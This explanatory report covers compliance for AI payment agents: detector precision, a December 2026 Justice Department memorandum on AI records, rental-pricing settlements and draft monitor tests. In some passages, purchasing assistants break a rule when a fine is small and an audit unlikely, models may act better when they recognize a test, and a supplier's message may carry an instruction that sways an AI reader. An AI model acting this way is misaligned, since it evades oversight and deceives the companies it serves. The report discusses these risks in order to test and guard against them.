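| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alerts, 90 would flag corrupt payments, a precision of about 0.9 percent. Staff would have to review about 112 alerts for each corrupt payment they found. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing them all would occupy about two people full time for a year.

The detector is still useful, because someone who picked payments at random would have to review 10,000, on average, to find one bribe. But reviewers who see more than a hundred false alarms for every bribe may start closing alerts without reading them. To make half the alerts correct while still catching the same share of bribes, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent.

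A second check is a more realistic way to improve precision. If it had the same error rates as the first and examined only the 10,089 flagged payments, 81 corrupt payments and about 100 honest ones would stay flagged, for a precision of about 45 percent. It would miss nine bribes that the first check caught. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is more likely for a language model and a search of customs records than for two language models that read the same invoice.

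The same issue affects repeated bribes. The equipment maker's twelve corrupt invoices are identical, so a detector that misses the first may miss them all. If the detections were independent, a detector with only 20 percent recall would catch at least one of the twelve about 93 percent of the time. Scoring the broker's whole account would work better, because the account changes with every payment.

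A company can calculate a detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real bribes, by investigating the alerts. Recall, the share of bribes it catches, is much harder to measure because nobody knows how many it missed. The usual solution is to plant invented cases among real payments. If the detector catches 45 of 50, its measured recall is 90 percent, but a sample that small is consistent with a true figure from about 79 to 96 percent. The invented cases also need to resemble real bribes, because a detector could catch all 50 if they were too obvious and still miss real ones.

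### What use in the field has shown

Organizations already use such tools. Vedanta and Kumaraguru cite Alice, a tool that Brazil's federal comptroller offers to states and municipalities for finding suspicious public tenders, and China's use of AI to look for corruption in public bidding. These examples show that the tools are in use, but not what share of bribes a company's own software would catch.

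In the US settlements with SAP and Albemarle, prosecutors credited the companies' data analytics but didn't publish precision or recall. Even a detector with 90 percent recall in testing would miss any bribe among payments it never checks, and TD Bank's software left most transactions unchecked.

A company could collect better evidence by running a new detector alongside its existing checks for several months. Staff would investigate every payment that either flagged, plus a random sample of those that neither flagged. This would show whether the detector found anything the existing checks had missed, though a small sample of unflagged payments would rarely include a bribe.

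### Bribes the agent pays and offers it receives

When the equipment maker's agent pays a bribe through a broker, the company's own records often don't show that the payment was a bribe. The company has the invoice, but the broker's bank has the record of the transfer to the official. The most useful tools are therefore link analysis, proof that the broker did the work, and a contractual right to inspect the broker's books.

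When a supplier offers the agent an inducement, there may be no payment to find. The offer could be a promise of good reviews or a line in a document that only software is likely to read. A human buyer might hear an offer over dinner, but whatever influences the agent has to reach it as text, images or data, so the company can keep a copy of everything the agent read.

A detector that reads this material should look for benefits that depend on the agent's decision and identify who would receive them. A discount that goes to the equipment maker and appears in the contract is normal business, but a payment to an employee or to the business that supplied the agent is a warning sign. The detector also needs protection, because the same offer might influence an AI reviewer that reads it.

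The company can also test whether an offer changed a decision by adapting Liu's method of comparing the same case with and without the commission. Suppose the agent chose the corrupt broker after reading a message that promised it a reward. Engineers could give a copy of the agent the original file 100 times and the same file without the promise 100 times. If it chose the broker 60 times with the promise and 40 times without, the promise very probably made a difference. With only ten runs of each, six against four could easily be chance, because AI models can give different answers to the same question.

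## October to December 2026: the Justice Department writes guidance for AI agents

Engineers can run that comparison only if the company has kept the broker's message and the instructions the agent had when it read the message. In a memorandum on AI dated December 3, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether companies keep such records. Over the previous year, the Justice Department had reorganized many of the offices that will use the memorandum.

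### Who prosecutes companies now

In January 2026 the administration announced a National Fraud Enforcement Division to fight fraud against federal programs, businesses, nonprofits and private citizens. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had also dissolved several specialized offices, including the Money Laundering and Asset Recovery Section, which had prosecuted TD Bank. The new division was less than six months old when Law360's *DOJ Envisions 'Full-Fledged Law Firm' To Combat Gov't Fraud* reported that it was rapidly reshaping the Department. White-collar lawyers said it was also leading more companies to investigate themselves.

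On October 1, 2026, the Department released a memorandum on charging companies with fraud. Prosecutors "must place great weight" on factors including whether a case involves government programs, threats to national security or immigration offenses, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. MLex reported that the law firm Mayer Brown called it the Department's most detailed explanation so far of how the new division will approach companies.

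Foreign bribery appears to have stayed with the Criminal Division. Gibson Dunn's lawyers wrote in February that the FCPA Unit had survived as a separate section, although the Department had cut the unit's staff by more than half. According to Park's *Statement from A. Tysen Duva* (2026), Duva, who heads the Criminal Division, discussed the foreign-bribery guidelines and the Balt and Scoular cases with compliance professionals in July.

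The equipment maker's customs bribes would therefore probably go to the Criminal Division. The Fraud Division would be more likely to take the case if the payment agent had paid a US supplier's inflated invoices and the company had passed the cost on to a federal agency. That case would also rank higher under the October memorandum because it would involve a government program. Either way, the relevant division's Assistant Attorney General would have to approve a settlement under the Corporate Enforcement Policy, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

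In November the Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the Department's main link to a similar group at the White House, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Its stated purpose includes ensuring that AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. Within a month the task force had helped produce guidance that covers both criminals who use AI to commit crimes and companies whose software pays the wrong broker, although the wording of its purpose suggests the criminals more than the companies.

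The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memorandum dated January 9, set up a separate group to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. That group has no evident role in judging compliance programs.

### Whom the December memorandum covers

Blanche sent the nine-page memorandum to the heads of all the Department's components and to every U.S. attorney, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). The memorandum supplements the section on compliance programs in the Justice Manual, the Department's handbook for prosecutors. It also supplements the 2024 Evaluation, which is good evidence that the Evaluation is still in use. The Department's AI questions had previously been in a Criminal Division document, and the memorandum extends instructions on AI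 to other prosecutors, including fraud prosecutors and U.S. attorneys.

The memorandum also defines AI differently. Blanche ties "Super Intelligence" to 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Robinson points out that this could cover many ordinary business tools. The 2024 definition expressly excluded software that follows only rules written by people, but the statute has no such exclusion. A simple program that pays every invoice under $50,000 makes decisions, so a prosecutor could argue that it counts. The company could reply that the statute also describes systems that build models of what they perceive, which a fixed rule does not do. As with the 2024 definition, the dispute would rarely matter much.

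Five of the memorandum's six principles cover criminal liability, the difference between weak controls and criminal intent, the three basic questions about a program, delegating work to AI, and records.

### Liability still depends on people

"Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," Blanche writes. Unexpected behavior by an AI system does not create criminal liability on its own, but giving a task to software doesn't protect a company or its staff from liability. Prosecutors must still show that responsible people took part in the crime with the mental state the offense requires, or with willful blindness where the law on that offense accepts it.

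The older cases on corporate knowledge already suggested this position, so the memorandum does not change the equipment maker's exposure to a bribery charge.

In a footnote, Blanche reminds prosecutors that they also have civil tools, and cites the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly bill the government for money it doesn't owe. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, and whistleblowers can bring cases on its behalf. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud.

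Suppose the equipment was going to a US military base abroad, and the company billed the Army for the broker's $480,000. The government does not reimburse bribes, so at least part of that bill was false. If the whole amount counted as the loss, the company could owe $1.44 million plus penalties, even if prosecutors could not prove bribery.

Under the False Claims Act, the government would still have to show that someone was at least reckless. The Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that liability depends on what the defendant actually believed. A manager who knew that the payment agent was producing warnings about foreign brokers and that nobody opened them might count as reckless without knowing about any bribe. That makes the act a more serious threat than the FCPA to a company that did not monitor its payment agent, but only if federal money was involved.

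### Weak controls are not proof of intent

Prosecutors may conclude that a company's controls were poor without "necessarily establishing mental state or other elements of an offense under most statutes". In the equipment maker's case, a prosecutor who thinks a $50,000 limit was a hopeless safeguard against bribery still has to find a person with corrupt intent.

The word "most" matters to banks because Blanche's footnote on exceptions names the Bank Secrecy Act, under which an inadequate program against money laundering is a central part of the crime. TD Bank's failure to monitor transactions was therefore part of its crime, and it also hurt the bank's request for leniency.

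The FCPA's rule on internal accounting controls falls somewhere between the two, because inadequate controls are enough for a civil case but not for a criminal one. An email in which the finance director wrote "we know the limit won't stop a bribe, leave it" would be much stronger evidence of a willful violation than the limit itself.

The second principle also protects companies in the opposite situation, because misconduct does not by itself show that a program was ineffective. The Department had already made this point in 2024. According to Smalley, Blanche adds that detecting misconduct in time to fix and report it "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively". In the Evaluation, the Department had told prosecutors that they "should" see such detection as a strong indicator of an effective program. The word "can" gives them a little more freedom to disagree,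 although the change may only reflect a different drafter.

If the equipment maker's detector flagged the second invoice and staff stopped the payments, the company could present the case as proof that its program worked. That argument would be harder to make if the alert came from the broker's bank.

Blanche keeps the Department's three established questions about the overall program's design, resources and results. Smalley reports that companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do, which tools they use to track and reduce its risks, and how managers learn about incidents and respond. Prosecutors will also consider how well a company's leaders appear to understand those risks. The equipment maker's board minutes could help the company if they recorded a discussion of what the agent might do with a foreign broker, but could hurt it if they recorded only the money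 saved on clerks.

### What the company let the software do

The principle on delegation fills the clearest gap in the 2024 questions, which did not specifically address software that spends a company's money. Prosecutors should now examine what the company permitted the AI system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks of the work.

That last test depends more on the agent's task than on its technology. If the company set its $50,000 limit for payments to US office suppliers, then kept the same limit when it let the agent pay foreign brokers, prosecutors could argue that its controls became inadequate on the day it made that change.

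Blanche writes that "technical permissions and instructions to 'follow the law'" do not by themselves establish that controls are effective. The equipment maker's limit and a signed mandate under Google's payment protocol are both technical permissions, and all twelve invoices could have complied with both. Adding a line that tells the agent never to pay bribes would not be enough either. Experiments by Okamoto and colleagues support Blanche's skepticism. Some of the purchasing assistants they tested followed a rule perfectly until they learned that the fine was small and an audit was unlikely.

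The words "by themselves" matter because permissions and instructions still have some value. A company that banned payments for undocumented services, tested whether its agent obeyed the ban, and had someone compare the broker's fees with shipping records would have a reasonable answer. The same ban with no tests would resemble the paper program that Krawiec described in 2003.

The person responsible for an agent also needs the time and authority to oversee it. Suppose the equipment maker gave this role to its purchasing manager, but the manager received 300 alerts a day and had no power to suspend a payee. The company could name who was responsible but would struggle to show that its controls were reasonable.

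Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, went somewhat further when the Department of Justice announced the memorandum, saying the public is better protected when companies "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". His statement is not part of the guidance. Monitoring every payment in real time would be hard for the equipment maker, so having a person review payments to foreign brokers is probably more realistic.

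### A reliable account of what happened

Prosecutors should evaluate whether a company's records allow "a reliable account" of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions surrounding its use of AI, and of what the AI system did. For the equipment maker, that could involve the following records:

| Part of the account | Record the company would need | How it could go missing |
|---|---|---|
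| Instructions | Every version of the agent's instructions, with dates and the name of whoever changed them | An engineer overwrites the old version. |
| Decisions | Who approved the broker, and on what evidence | The buyer approved the broker by phone. |
| Warnings | The agent's alerts, and who opened them | The software supplier deletes alerts after a month. |
| Human actions | Replies to the agent's queries under a named person's account | Several employees share one login. |
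| The AI system's actions | The documents it read and the payments it sent | Only the final payment reaches the ledger. |

The first four rows could decide a criminal case because they can show what the buyer did after learning about the bribes. The same records could also clear a manager who never opened the warnings.

In the last row, Blanche refers to what the AI system did, which is easier to establish than why it did it. A company can record, for example, that the agent opened the broker's invoice at 9:14, did not open the shipping file, and sent $40,000 at 9:15.

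The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and third parties. The equipment maker could test this by giving an internal auditor a week to trace one of last year's payments from start to finish. The auditor might need the ledger, the agent's logs, the bank's confirmation and the messages the agent exchanged with the broker's software. If the software supplier refused to provide its records, the company would find the gap in its contract before prosecutors did.

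A second sample question is whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins or a duty to preserve it arises. Default settings can make this impossible. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Microsoft feature that gives AI agents their own identities, so that a company's records can show whether an agent or its user requested access to a system. The preview starts with two coding assistants, but the same problem arises with payments. If a payment agent worked through the buyer's account, the records would not show which of them had approved a purchase.

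Microsoft keeps these sign-in and audit logs for seven days on its free tier and 30 days on paid ones, unless the customer sends them elsewhere. If the broker sent one invoice a month and investigators arrived the day after the twelfth payment, the 30-day logs would cover about one of the twelve payments. If they arrived six months later, the logs would cover none. Even complete logs would show sign-ins and administrative changes, but not most of what the agent read and did.

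Other monitoring has gaps too. A Microsoft firewall can inspect what agents exchange with outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI to other software, but it can't detect servers running on an employee's computer. TD Bank's experience suggests that a company should list such gaps before relying on its records.

A company may also need to show that the agent itself, not an intruder, took an action. On December 5, the FBI warned that intruders hijack service accounts and other software identities because activity from them blends into normal business. It urged organizations to preserve sign-in and audit records. A thief who took over the payment agent's account could send money to a new broker, and without those records the company might be unable to tell the theft from a bribe.

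New York's financial regulator is asking similar questions about consumers. In a request for information on December 3, it warned that firms may not always be able to verify whether a user or an AI agent took an action. It also asked how firms document an agent's reasoning and a customer's permission. Answers are due by February 16, 2027.

### Zero data retention

Blanche gives zero data retention as one example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Under this arrangement, the AI provider does not store the customer's prompts or the model's outputs after processing them, with exceptions that vary by provider. Companies choose it to protect trade secrets and personal data. Prosecutors are to consider whether the choice was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence.

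Zero data retention with an AI provider covers only the provider's copy. The equipment maker could still save every prompt and output on its own servers, and then prosecutors would have little to complain about. The risk is that the provider stores nothing while the customer assumes the provider has a copy. When a subpoena arrived, the company could not order anyone to stop deleting the records, because nobody had stored them.

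Storing the agent's records costs too little to justify keeping none. If each of its 60,000 annual payments produced a megabyte of text and images, a year's records would take up 60 gigabytes. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge foreign bribery and six to charge criminal accounting violations. Six years of records would take up 360 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive hard drive.

Storing prompts does create a security risk, but a promise not to store them may offer less protection than it seems to. According to McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million bait prompts to AI providers and identified three providers that intruders had breached. Promises of zero data retention did not hold, and within hours someone tested cloud-computing keys stolen from the prompts. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping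 passwords and keys out of such prompts and so benefits from the alarm. Still, the result suggests that a thief could have a record of prompts that the customer itself lacks.

The records principle is weakest against a company that would rather not know. If the equipment maker keeps no logs, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the buyer knew about the bribes. Without a chargeable offense, they may never evaluate the compliance program, and the company would face no consequences for the missing logs. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is still a crime, even if the investigation hasn't started, and a manager who chose zero data retention so that no one could trace the broker's payments would look willfully blind. But prosecutors would need evidence of the motive in either case, and a company that says it was protecting its customers' privacy will often be telling the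 truth.

### Records and privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also requires companies it covers to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A payment agent's files could contain employees' messages, a broker's home address and copies of passports. If the equipment maker has a German subsidiary, keeping all of this for six years in case US prosecutors ask for it could break European law.

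Blanche writes that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations". This reassures companies, but it makes the conflict harder to resolve, because the German subsidiary can't tell a European regulator that US law requires it to keep the logs. Even if US law did require it, the European rule that lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation covers only obligations under EU or member-state law. The subsidiary would need another justification, such as its own legitimate interest in preventing bribery, and would have to weigh that interest against the privacy of the people in the files.

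Robinson thinks readers should watch, among other things, how prosecutors treat retention choices that companies make because of privacy laws. Under the Department's existing policy on cooperation, a company that says foreign privacy law prevents it from handing over documents must prove it and look for lawful ways to preserve and produce them. So prosecutors will probably want similar proof from a company that says privacy law prevented it from keeping the documents.

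The equipment maker could avoid much of the conflict by deciding in advance what each record is for. It needs the invoice, the shipping evidence, the agent's actions and the name of whoever answered its queries. It probably doesn't need the passport copies or employees' unrelated chats with the same AI model. It could store the agent's payment records separately, replace names with codes that only a few people can reverse, and schedule deletion, which staff can suspend when an investigation begins. Explaining those choices in writing before any investigation would help the company with both regulators and prosecutors.

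### What changed from the 2024 questions

Because the memorandum supplements the Evaluation, companies still have to answer the earlier questions about error rates, training and the human baseline. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Evaluation, September 2024 | Memorandum, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Criminal Division prosecutors | All components and U.S. attorneys |
| Definition of AI | Excludes software that follows only rules written by people | Uses a statute with no express exclusion |
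| Criminal liability | Covers compliance programs, not the elements of crimes | AI does not change the elements of an offense |
| Authority given to AI | Is the technology used only for its intended purposes? | What did the company permit, and who was responsible for oversight? |
| Proof that controls work | Does the company monitor and test its technology? | Permissions and general instructions are not enough by themselves |
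| Records | Can compliance staff get the data they need, and does the company preserve business messages? | Can independent staff reconstruct what people and AI agents did? |
| Outside providers | Does the company oversee suppliers and other third parties? | Do the records extend to third parties, and was zero data retention reasonable? |

The change to records is probably the most important one for the equipment maker. In 2024 the company could have satisfied much of the section on data by giving compliance staff a searchable list of payments. That list would show twelve transfers of $40,000 but not the instructions, queries and warnings behind them.

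The row on authority matters almost as much. An agent that pays customs brokers is doing what the company intended, so a prosecutor who asked only about intended purposes might have heard nothing troubling. Asking what the company permitted the agent to do leads more directly to the decision to let software send money abroad on its own.

### No new obligations, and room to revise

Blanche writes that the Department will not act as a "general regulator" of AI. The memorandum doesn't require any particular technology, testing method, recordkeeping procedure or compliance structure. This partly reflects the Department's own rules. In *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, told Department employees that guidance is unlawful if it purports to directly affect private parties' rights and obligations without going through formal rulemaking.

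A prosecutor therefore can't charge the equipment maker for keeping bad logs. But the quality of its logs can affect how a case ends, so few companies with payment agents will treat the guidance as optional.

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the guidance should make the Department's assessments more predictable, and it partly does. Companies now know that prosecutors may ask about zero data retention, which few compliance officers would have guessed from the 2024 text, and that Blanche considers the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence informative. But the guidance doesn't specify how long to keep logs, so companies have to decide that themselves and defend their choice later.

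The task force may revise the memorandum as the technology changes, so the company could have to defend its program under different guidance. If the equipment maker's agent started paying the broker in 2027 and the case ended in 2033, prosecutors would probably judge the program by the 2033 guidance. The company should keep a dated copy of the version it followed and a note of how it applied each principle.

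Some early critics questioned whether the Department would apply the guidance evenly. Smalley notes that the guidance came out while the administration faced a backlash, including from some Republican lawmakers, over its reluctance to regulate AI. On December 4, the former federal prosecutor Andrew Weissmann wrote that the Department was plainly not applying it to the chipmaker Nvidia. Blanche had said he had no reason to think Nvidia was anything but a "good corporate citizen", but according to Weissmann, the company had never had a chief compliance officer and the Department had no known investigation into it.

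Prosecutors normally judge a compliance program as part of an investigation, so the lack of an investigation at Nvidia doesn't show that they have ignored the memorandum. Weissmann's complaint applies better to the earlier decision about which companies to investigate. The memorandum leaves that decision to prosecutors, and a company that expects friendly treatment has less reason to pay for the records Blanche describes.

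## What a settlement over a payment agent could require

As of early December 2026, no US corporate settlement appears to have imposed terms on an AI system that spends a company's money. The nearest precedents come from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which has restricted software that sets apartment rents. Although these are civil cases about coordinated prices rather than criminal cases about bribery, they show what the Department asks for when it wants to limit what an algorithm does and check the company's compliance.

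### The RealPage settlement

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them align their prices. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. In the Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed in November of that year, RealPage accepted limits on its data and its product's features without admitting wrongdoing.

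When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it generally may not use unpublished data from a competing landlord's building. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It may train only one model on competitors' rents, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved an offer. RealPage must retrain any model that breaks these rules.

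RealPage may still offer a feature that accepts recommended rents automatically, but each customer must set its own limits, including the largest increase or decrease. If the software can recommend rents 5 percent above the top of the market range, it must also be able to recommend rents 5 percent below the bottom. RealPage must not make it harder for customers to reject a recommendation, or reward them for accepting one. The term on automatic acceptance is the most relevant to a payment agent, because in both cases software acts within set limits without a person approving each decision.

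RealPage's monitor is more independent than TD Bank's. The Department of Justice does not have to choose from the three candidates RealPage proposes, and RealPage can object to the monitor's actions only on grounds of malfeasance. The monitor may inspect the software's code and "pseudocode", a plain-language description of the steps the code takes. RealPage must supply documents that show how it trains its models, how the software calculates a price, and whether the software uses confidential data. The monitor may hire consultants at RealPage's expense. The monitor serves for three years, which the Department can extend by up to 18 months.

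RealPage's compliance officer must audit the restricted features twice a year, and its general counsel must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

These terms don't require the monitor to test the software's recommendations. That makes sense for RealPage, because the alleged harm came largely from the data, and a monitor can trace data through code and documents. With a payment agent built on a language model, however, reading the code would show which files the agent can open and how much it can spend, but very little about whether it would pay a suspicious invoice. A monitor would have to test the agent with suspicious invoices to find that out.

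The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) criticized the settlement, asking the Department how the terms would stop RealPage from coordinating data exchange and setting common pricing rules. It also asked how much data a landlord could enter about a competitor's building. The settlement bars RealPage from training models on this data or showing it to other landlords, but its ban on using competitors' data to recommend rents does not cover it.

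The Justice Department told the court on May 1, 2026, that its settlement with RealPage fully resolved its concerns (Perlman 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge had approved the settlement by May 19 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The proposed settlement would last seven years, though the Justice Department could end it after four, according to the law firm Reed Smith. States that had also sued said the federal deal did not affect their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

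### A customer's settlement

The equipment maker is more like RealPage's customers than RealPage, since it would probably buy its payment agent from a software supplier. One customer, Willow Bridge, manages more than 240,000 apartments and agreed to a settlement in July 2026. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that Willow Bridge may use another company's pricing software only if the product doesn't rely on competitors' confidential data or pool data from Willow Bridge's own clients. Willow Bridge must give the Department 30 days' notice before switching products and submit a certification from the supplier. If it uses such software without an adequate certification, it gets a monitor.

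Willow Bridge must also audit its pricing staff and a random selection of its property staff every year. The Department may inspect the code of the pricing software that Willow Bridge developed itself.

Making the monitor conditional is a good idea for payment agents too, but the certification would need to cover different things. A supplier can certify what data its software uses because it knows this, but it can't honestly certify that an AI agent will never pay a bribe. It could instead certify that it keeps the agent's logs, gives notice before changing the model and takes no commissions from the customer's suppliers.

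### Draft terms for the equipment maker

Suppose the equipment maker signs a three-year deferred prosecution agreement over the twelve invoices. The terms below are inferred from existing settlements and official questions, and no prosecutor has proposed them.

| Subject | Draft term | Closest existing clause or question |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The company keeps a current list of every system that can approve or send money, with its limits, model, instructions and responsible manager. | TD Bank must regularly review which transactions its software covers. Under the December memorandum, prosecutors ask what a company permitted and who oversaw it. |
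| Limits by payee risk | An agent may pay a US office supplier up to $50,000 per invoice. It may pay a foreign supplier of goods up to $20,000 per invoice and $100,000 a year. | Under the Evaluation, prosecutors ask whether a company applies greater scrutiny to greater risks. RealPage's customers must set their own limits on automatic acceptance. |
| Human approval | Someone who did not choose the payee approves every payment to a person or business that deals with foreign officials for the company, after seeing proof of the work and other firms' fees. | SAP must check that third parties do the work described and that their pay is in line with the market. |
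| Logs | The company keeps the agent's instructions, the documents it read, its warnings and staff's replies for six years after each payment. | Under the December memorandum, prosecutors ask whether records allow a reliable account of what people and AI did. |
| Planted tests | Every quarter, an independent tester gives the agent and its human reviewers invented invoices and offers, some with signs of bribery. | Someone independent must test the settings of TD Bank's software. |
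| Detection rates | The company reports how many planted cases each control caught and missed, by type, and how many of its alerts were correct. | Under the Evaluation, prosecutors ask how a company measures accuracy, precision or recall. SAP must report its tests and their results. |
| Retesting | The company repeats the tests before an agent uses a new model, new instructions or a new power to pay. | TD Bank must write new scenarios for new products. Willow Bridge must give notice before it switches software. |
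| Failures | The company tells prosecutors within 30 days about a suspected bribe, a gap in its logs or monitoring, or a serious test failure. | SAP must disclose evidence of bribery. TD Bank got a smaller discount partly because it had not disclosed a gap in its monitoring. |

Under these terms, the broker's first $40,000 invoice would have gone to a person who had to look at proof of the work and other brokers' prices. That person might still have approved it, but the corrupt buyer could not have done so.

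The inventory should include simple programs that pay by fixed rules, so that nobody can leave one out by arguing that it isn't AI. It should also include the AI that compliance staff use to look for bribes. When Nicole Argentieri announced the 2024 questions, she said prosecutors would evaluate how companies manage AI risks "both in their business and in their compliance programs", according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*.

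The approval term needs an exception for ordinary taxes and duties. An importer may pay a customs authority thousands of times a year, and reviewers who had to approve every payment would have less time to review payments to brokers. The agent could pay duties without approval if the money went to a government account that staff had verified and the amount matched an official assessment.

In planted tests, the tester should use invented brokers, since a fake offer in a real broker's name could damage an honest business. The company must stop any planted payment before it reaches the bank and remove it from the ledger, or the test would make the books inaccurate. Very few people should know which cases are invented, but someone has to keep a sealed list so that staff don't report an invented bribe to prosecutors as a real one.

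Retesting is difficult when the supplier controls the model. A 30-day notice period like Willow Bridge's might delay an urgent security fix. According to Smalley, the December memorandum cites the White House Accord's call for internal controls that ensure the technology works as planned and for companies to detect and fix problems quickly. Delaying a security fix for a month would work against that, so the agreement could let the company install urgent fixes immediately, provided that people approved all foreign payments until the agent had passed its tests again.

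The RealPage settlement also suggests a restriction on what the paying agent may read. An agent that decides whether to pay a broker needs the invoice, the contract and the shipping records. It doesn't need the broker's sales messages, where a promise of a good review or a hidden instruction is most likely to appear. The restriction should cover the content of those messages however it reaches the agent. If it covered only messages sent directly to the agent, the buyer could paste the broker's promise into the supplier file. AAI's question about data that landlords enter themselves concerns the same kind of gap.

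Executives would have to sign a certification at the end of the agreement. The chief executive could honestly certify that the company had run the tests, reported all the results and acted on the failures. A certification that no agent would pay a bribe would be worthless, because nobody could know that.

### A monitor's first year

Prosecutors might leave the equipment maker to report on its own progress, as they did with SAP. If they required a monitor, TD Bank's schedule would allow about nine months for the first report. This plan fits that schedule:

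| Time | What the monitor does | What would need fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 and 2 | Hires a software engineer and writes the work plan and budget. Matches every payment on the company's bank statements to a named person or an agent on the inventory. | A payment that matches neither |
| Months 3 and 4 | Traces 30 past payments from the agent's instructions to the bank's confirmation. Tries to raise a limit, add a payee and approve a payment, each with only one employee's login. | A payment that the monitor can't reconstruct, or an attempt that succeeds |
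| Months 3 to 12 | Adds one invented invoice a week to the work of the people who approve payments to brokers | A reviewer who approves a suspicious invoice |
| Months 5 and 6 | Gives a copy of the agent 300 invented invoices with signs of bribery and 300 ordinary ones | A suspicious invoice that the copy would pay, or so many blocked ordinary ones that staff would start to override it |
| Months 7 to 9 | Interviews staff, investigates the failures and writes the first report | Warnings that staff saw and ignored |
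| Months 10 to 12 | Repeats the tests on any control that the company has changed | A fix that didn't work, or that caused a new problem |

Matching the bank statements comes first because every later test depends on it. If the company has forgotten about a program that pays brokers, a perfect score for the agent on the list would be misleading. The same kind of check would have exposed the gap at TD Bank.

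The monitor should test a copy of the agent with the same model, instructions, tools and files as the real one. A copy that can't look up supplier records might pay an invoice that the real agent would flag. The invented invoices should also look like the company's real ones, with the usual mistakes and abbreviations, because some models may behave better when they recognize a test.

The test includes ordinary invoices because an agent that refused to pay anything would get a perfect score on the suspicious ones. If the agent stopped 60 of the 300 ordinary invoices, staff would soon get used to overriding it, and they might override it for the corrupt broker too.

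### How many test invoices are enough

A monitor can show that an agent rarely pays suspicious invoices, but can't prove that it never does. If the agent pays a fraction *p* of such invoices, the chance that it pays none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. So after 300 trials with no failures, the monitor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

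Lower rates require much larger tests:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95 percent confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.5 percent | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

This measures how the agent treats suspicious invoices, not how many of the company's real invoices are corrupt. It also applies only to the kinds of invoice tested. If the 300 trials were split equally among six types of bribe, a perfect score on the 50 trials for one type would show only that the failure rate for that type was below about 6 percent. The monitor should therefore use all 300 trials for the type that matters most, which for the equipment maker is a customs broker's bill, and run smaller tests for the others.

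The trials also have to be independent, and this is the easiest condition to break. A monitor could write 30 invoices and make ten versions of each by changing the date and the amount. If the agent treated all ten versions alike, the test would in effect have only 30 trials, and a perfect score would show only that the failure rate was below about 10 percent. Writing 300 different cases at half an hour each would take one investigator about four weeks, though running them might take an afternoon.

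A rule that allows no failures would often reject agents that meet the standard. An agent that pays 0.5 percent of suspicious invoices, half the 1 percent limit, would still fail at least one of 300 trials about 78 percent of the time. The monitor could allow one failure, but would have to decide that in advance and run 473 trials to support the same conclusion. Adding trials only after seeing a failure would make the result less reliable than it appears.

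For the same reason, a single failure should not count as a breach of the agreement. After a failure, the company should have to find the cause and have people approve similar payments until it has fixed the problem. Prosecutors could declare a breach only if the company hid a failure or did nothing about it.

The weekly invoices for human reviewers provide a smaller sample, about 40 over ten months. If the reviewers caught all 40, their failure rate would probably be below about 7 percent. That is less certain than the result for the agent, but companies rarely have any such figure for the people who approve their payments. The equipment maker could also use it to answer the Evaluation's question about the baseline of human decision-making.

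### Which terms would support sentencing credit

Most of the draft terms correspond to something that the Sentencing Guidelines require of an effective program:

- The inventory supports the periodic risk assessment and shows who is responsible for each agent.
- The payment limits and human approval count as standards and internal controls.
- The logs, planted tests and detection rates help the company monitor for crime and evaluate its program.
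- Retesting, and fixing what the tests reveal, show that the company corrects weaknesses.

None of them would earn the three points on its own. A judge would still look at the whole program, including training, discipline and whether staff could safely report a suspicious broker.

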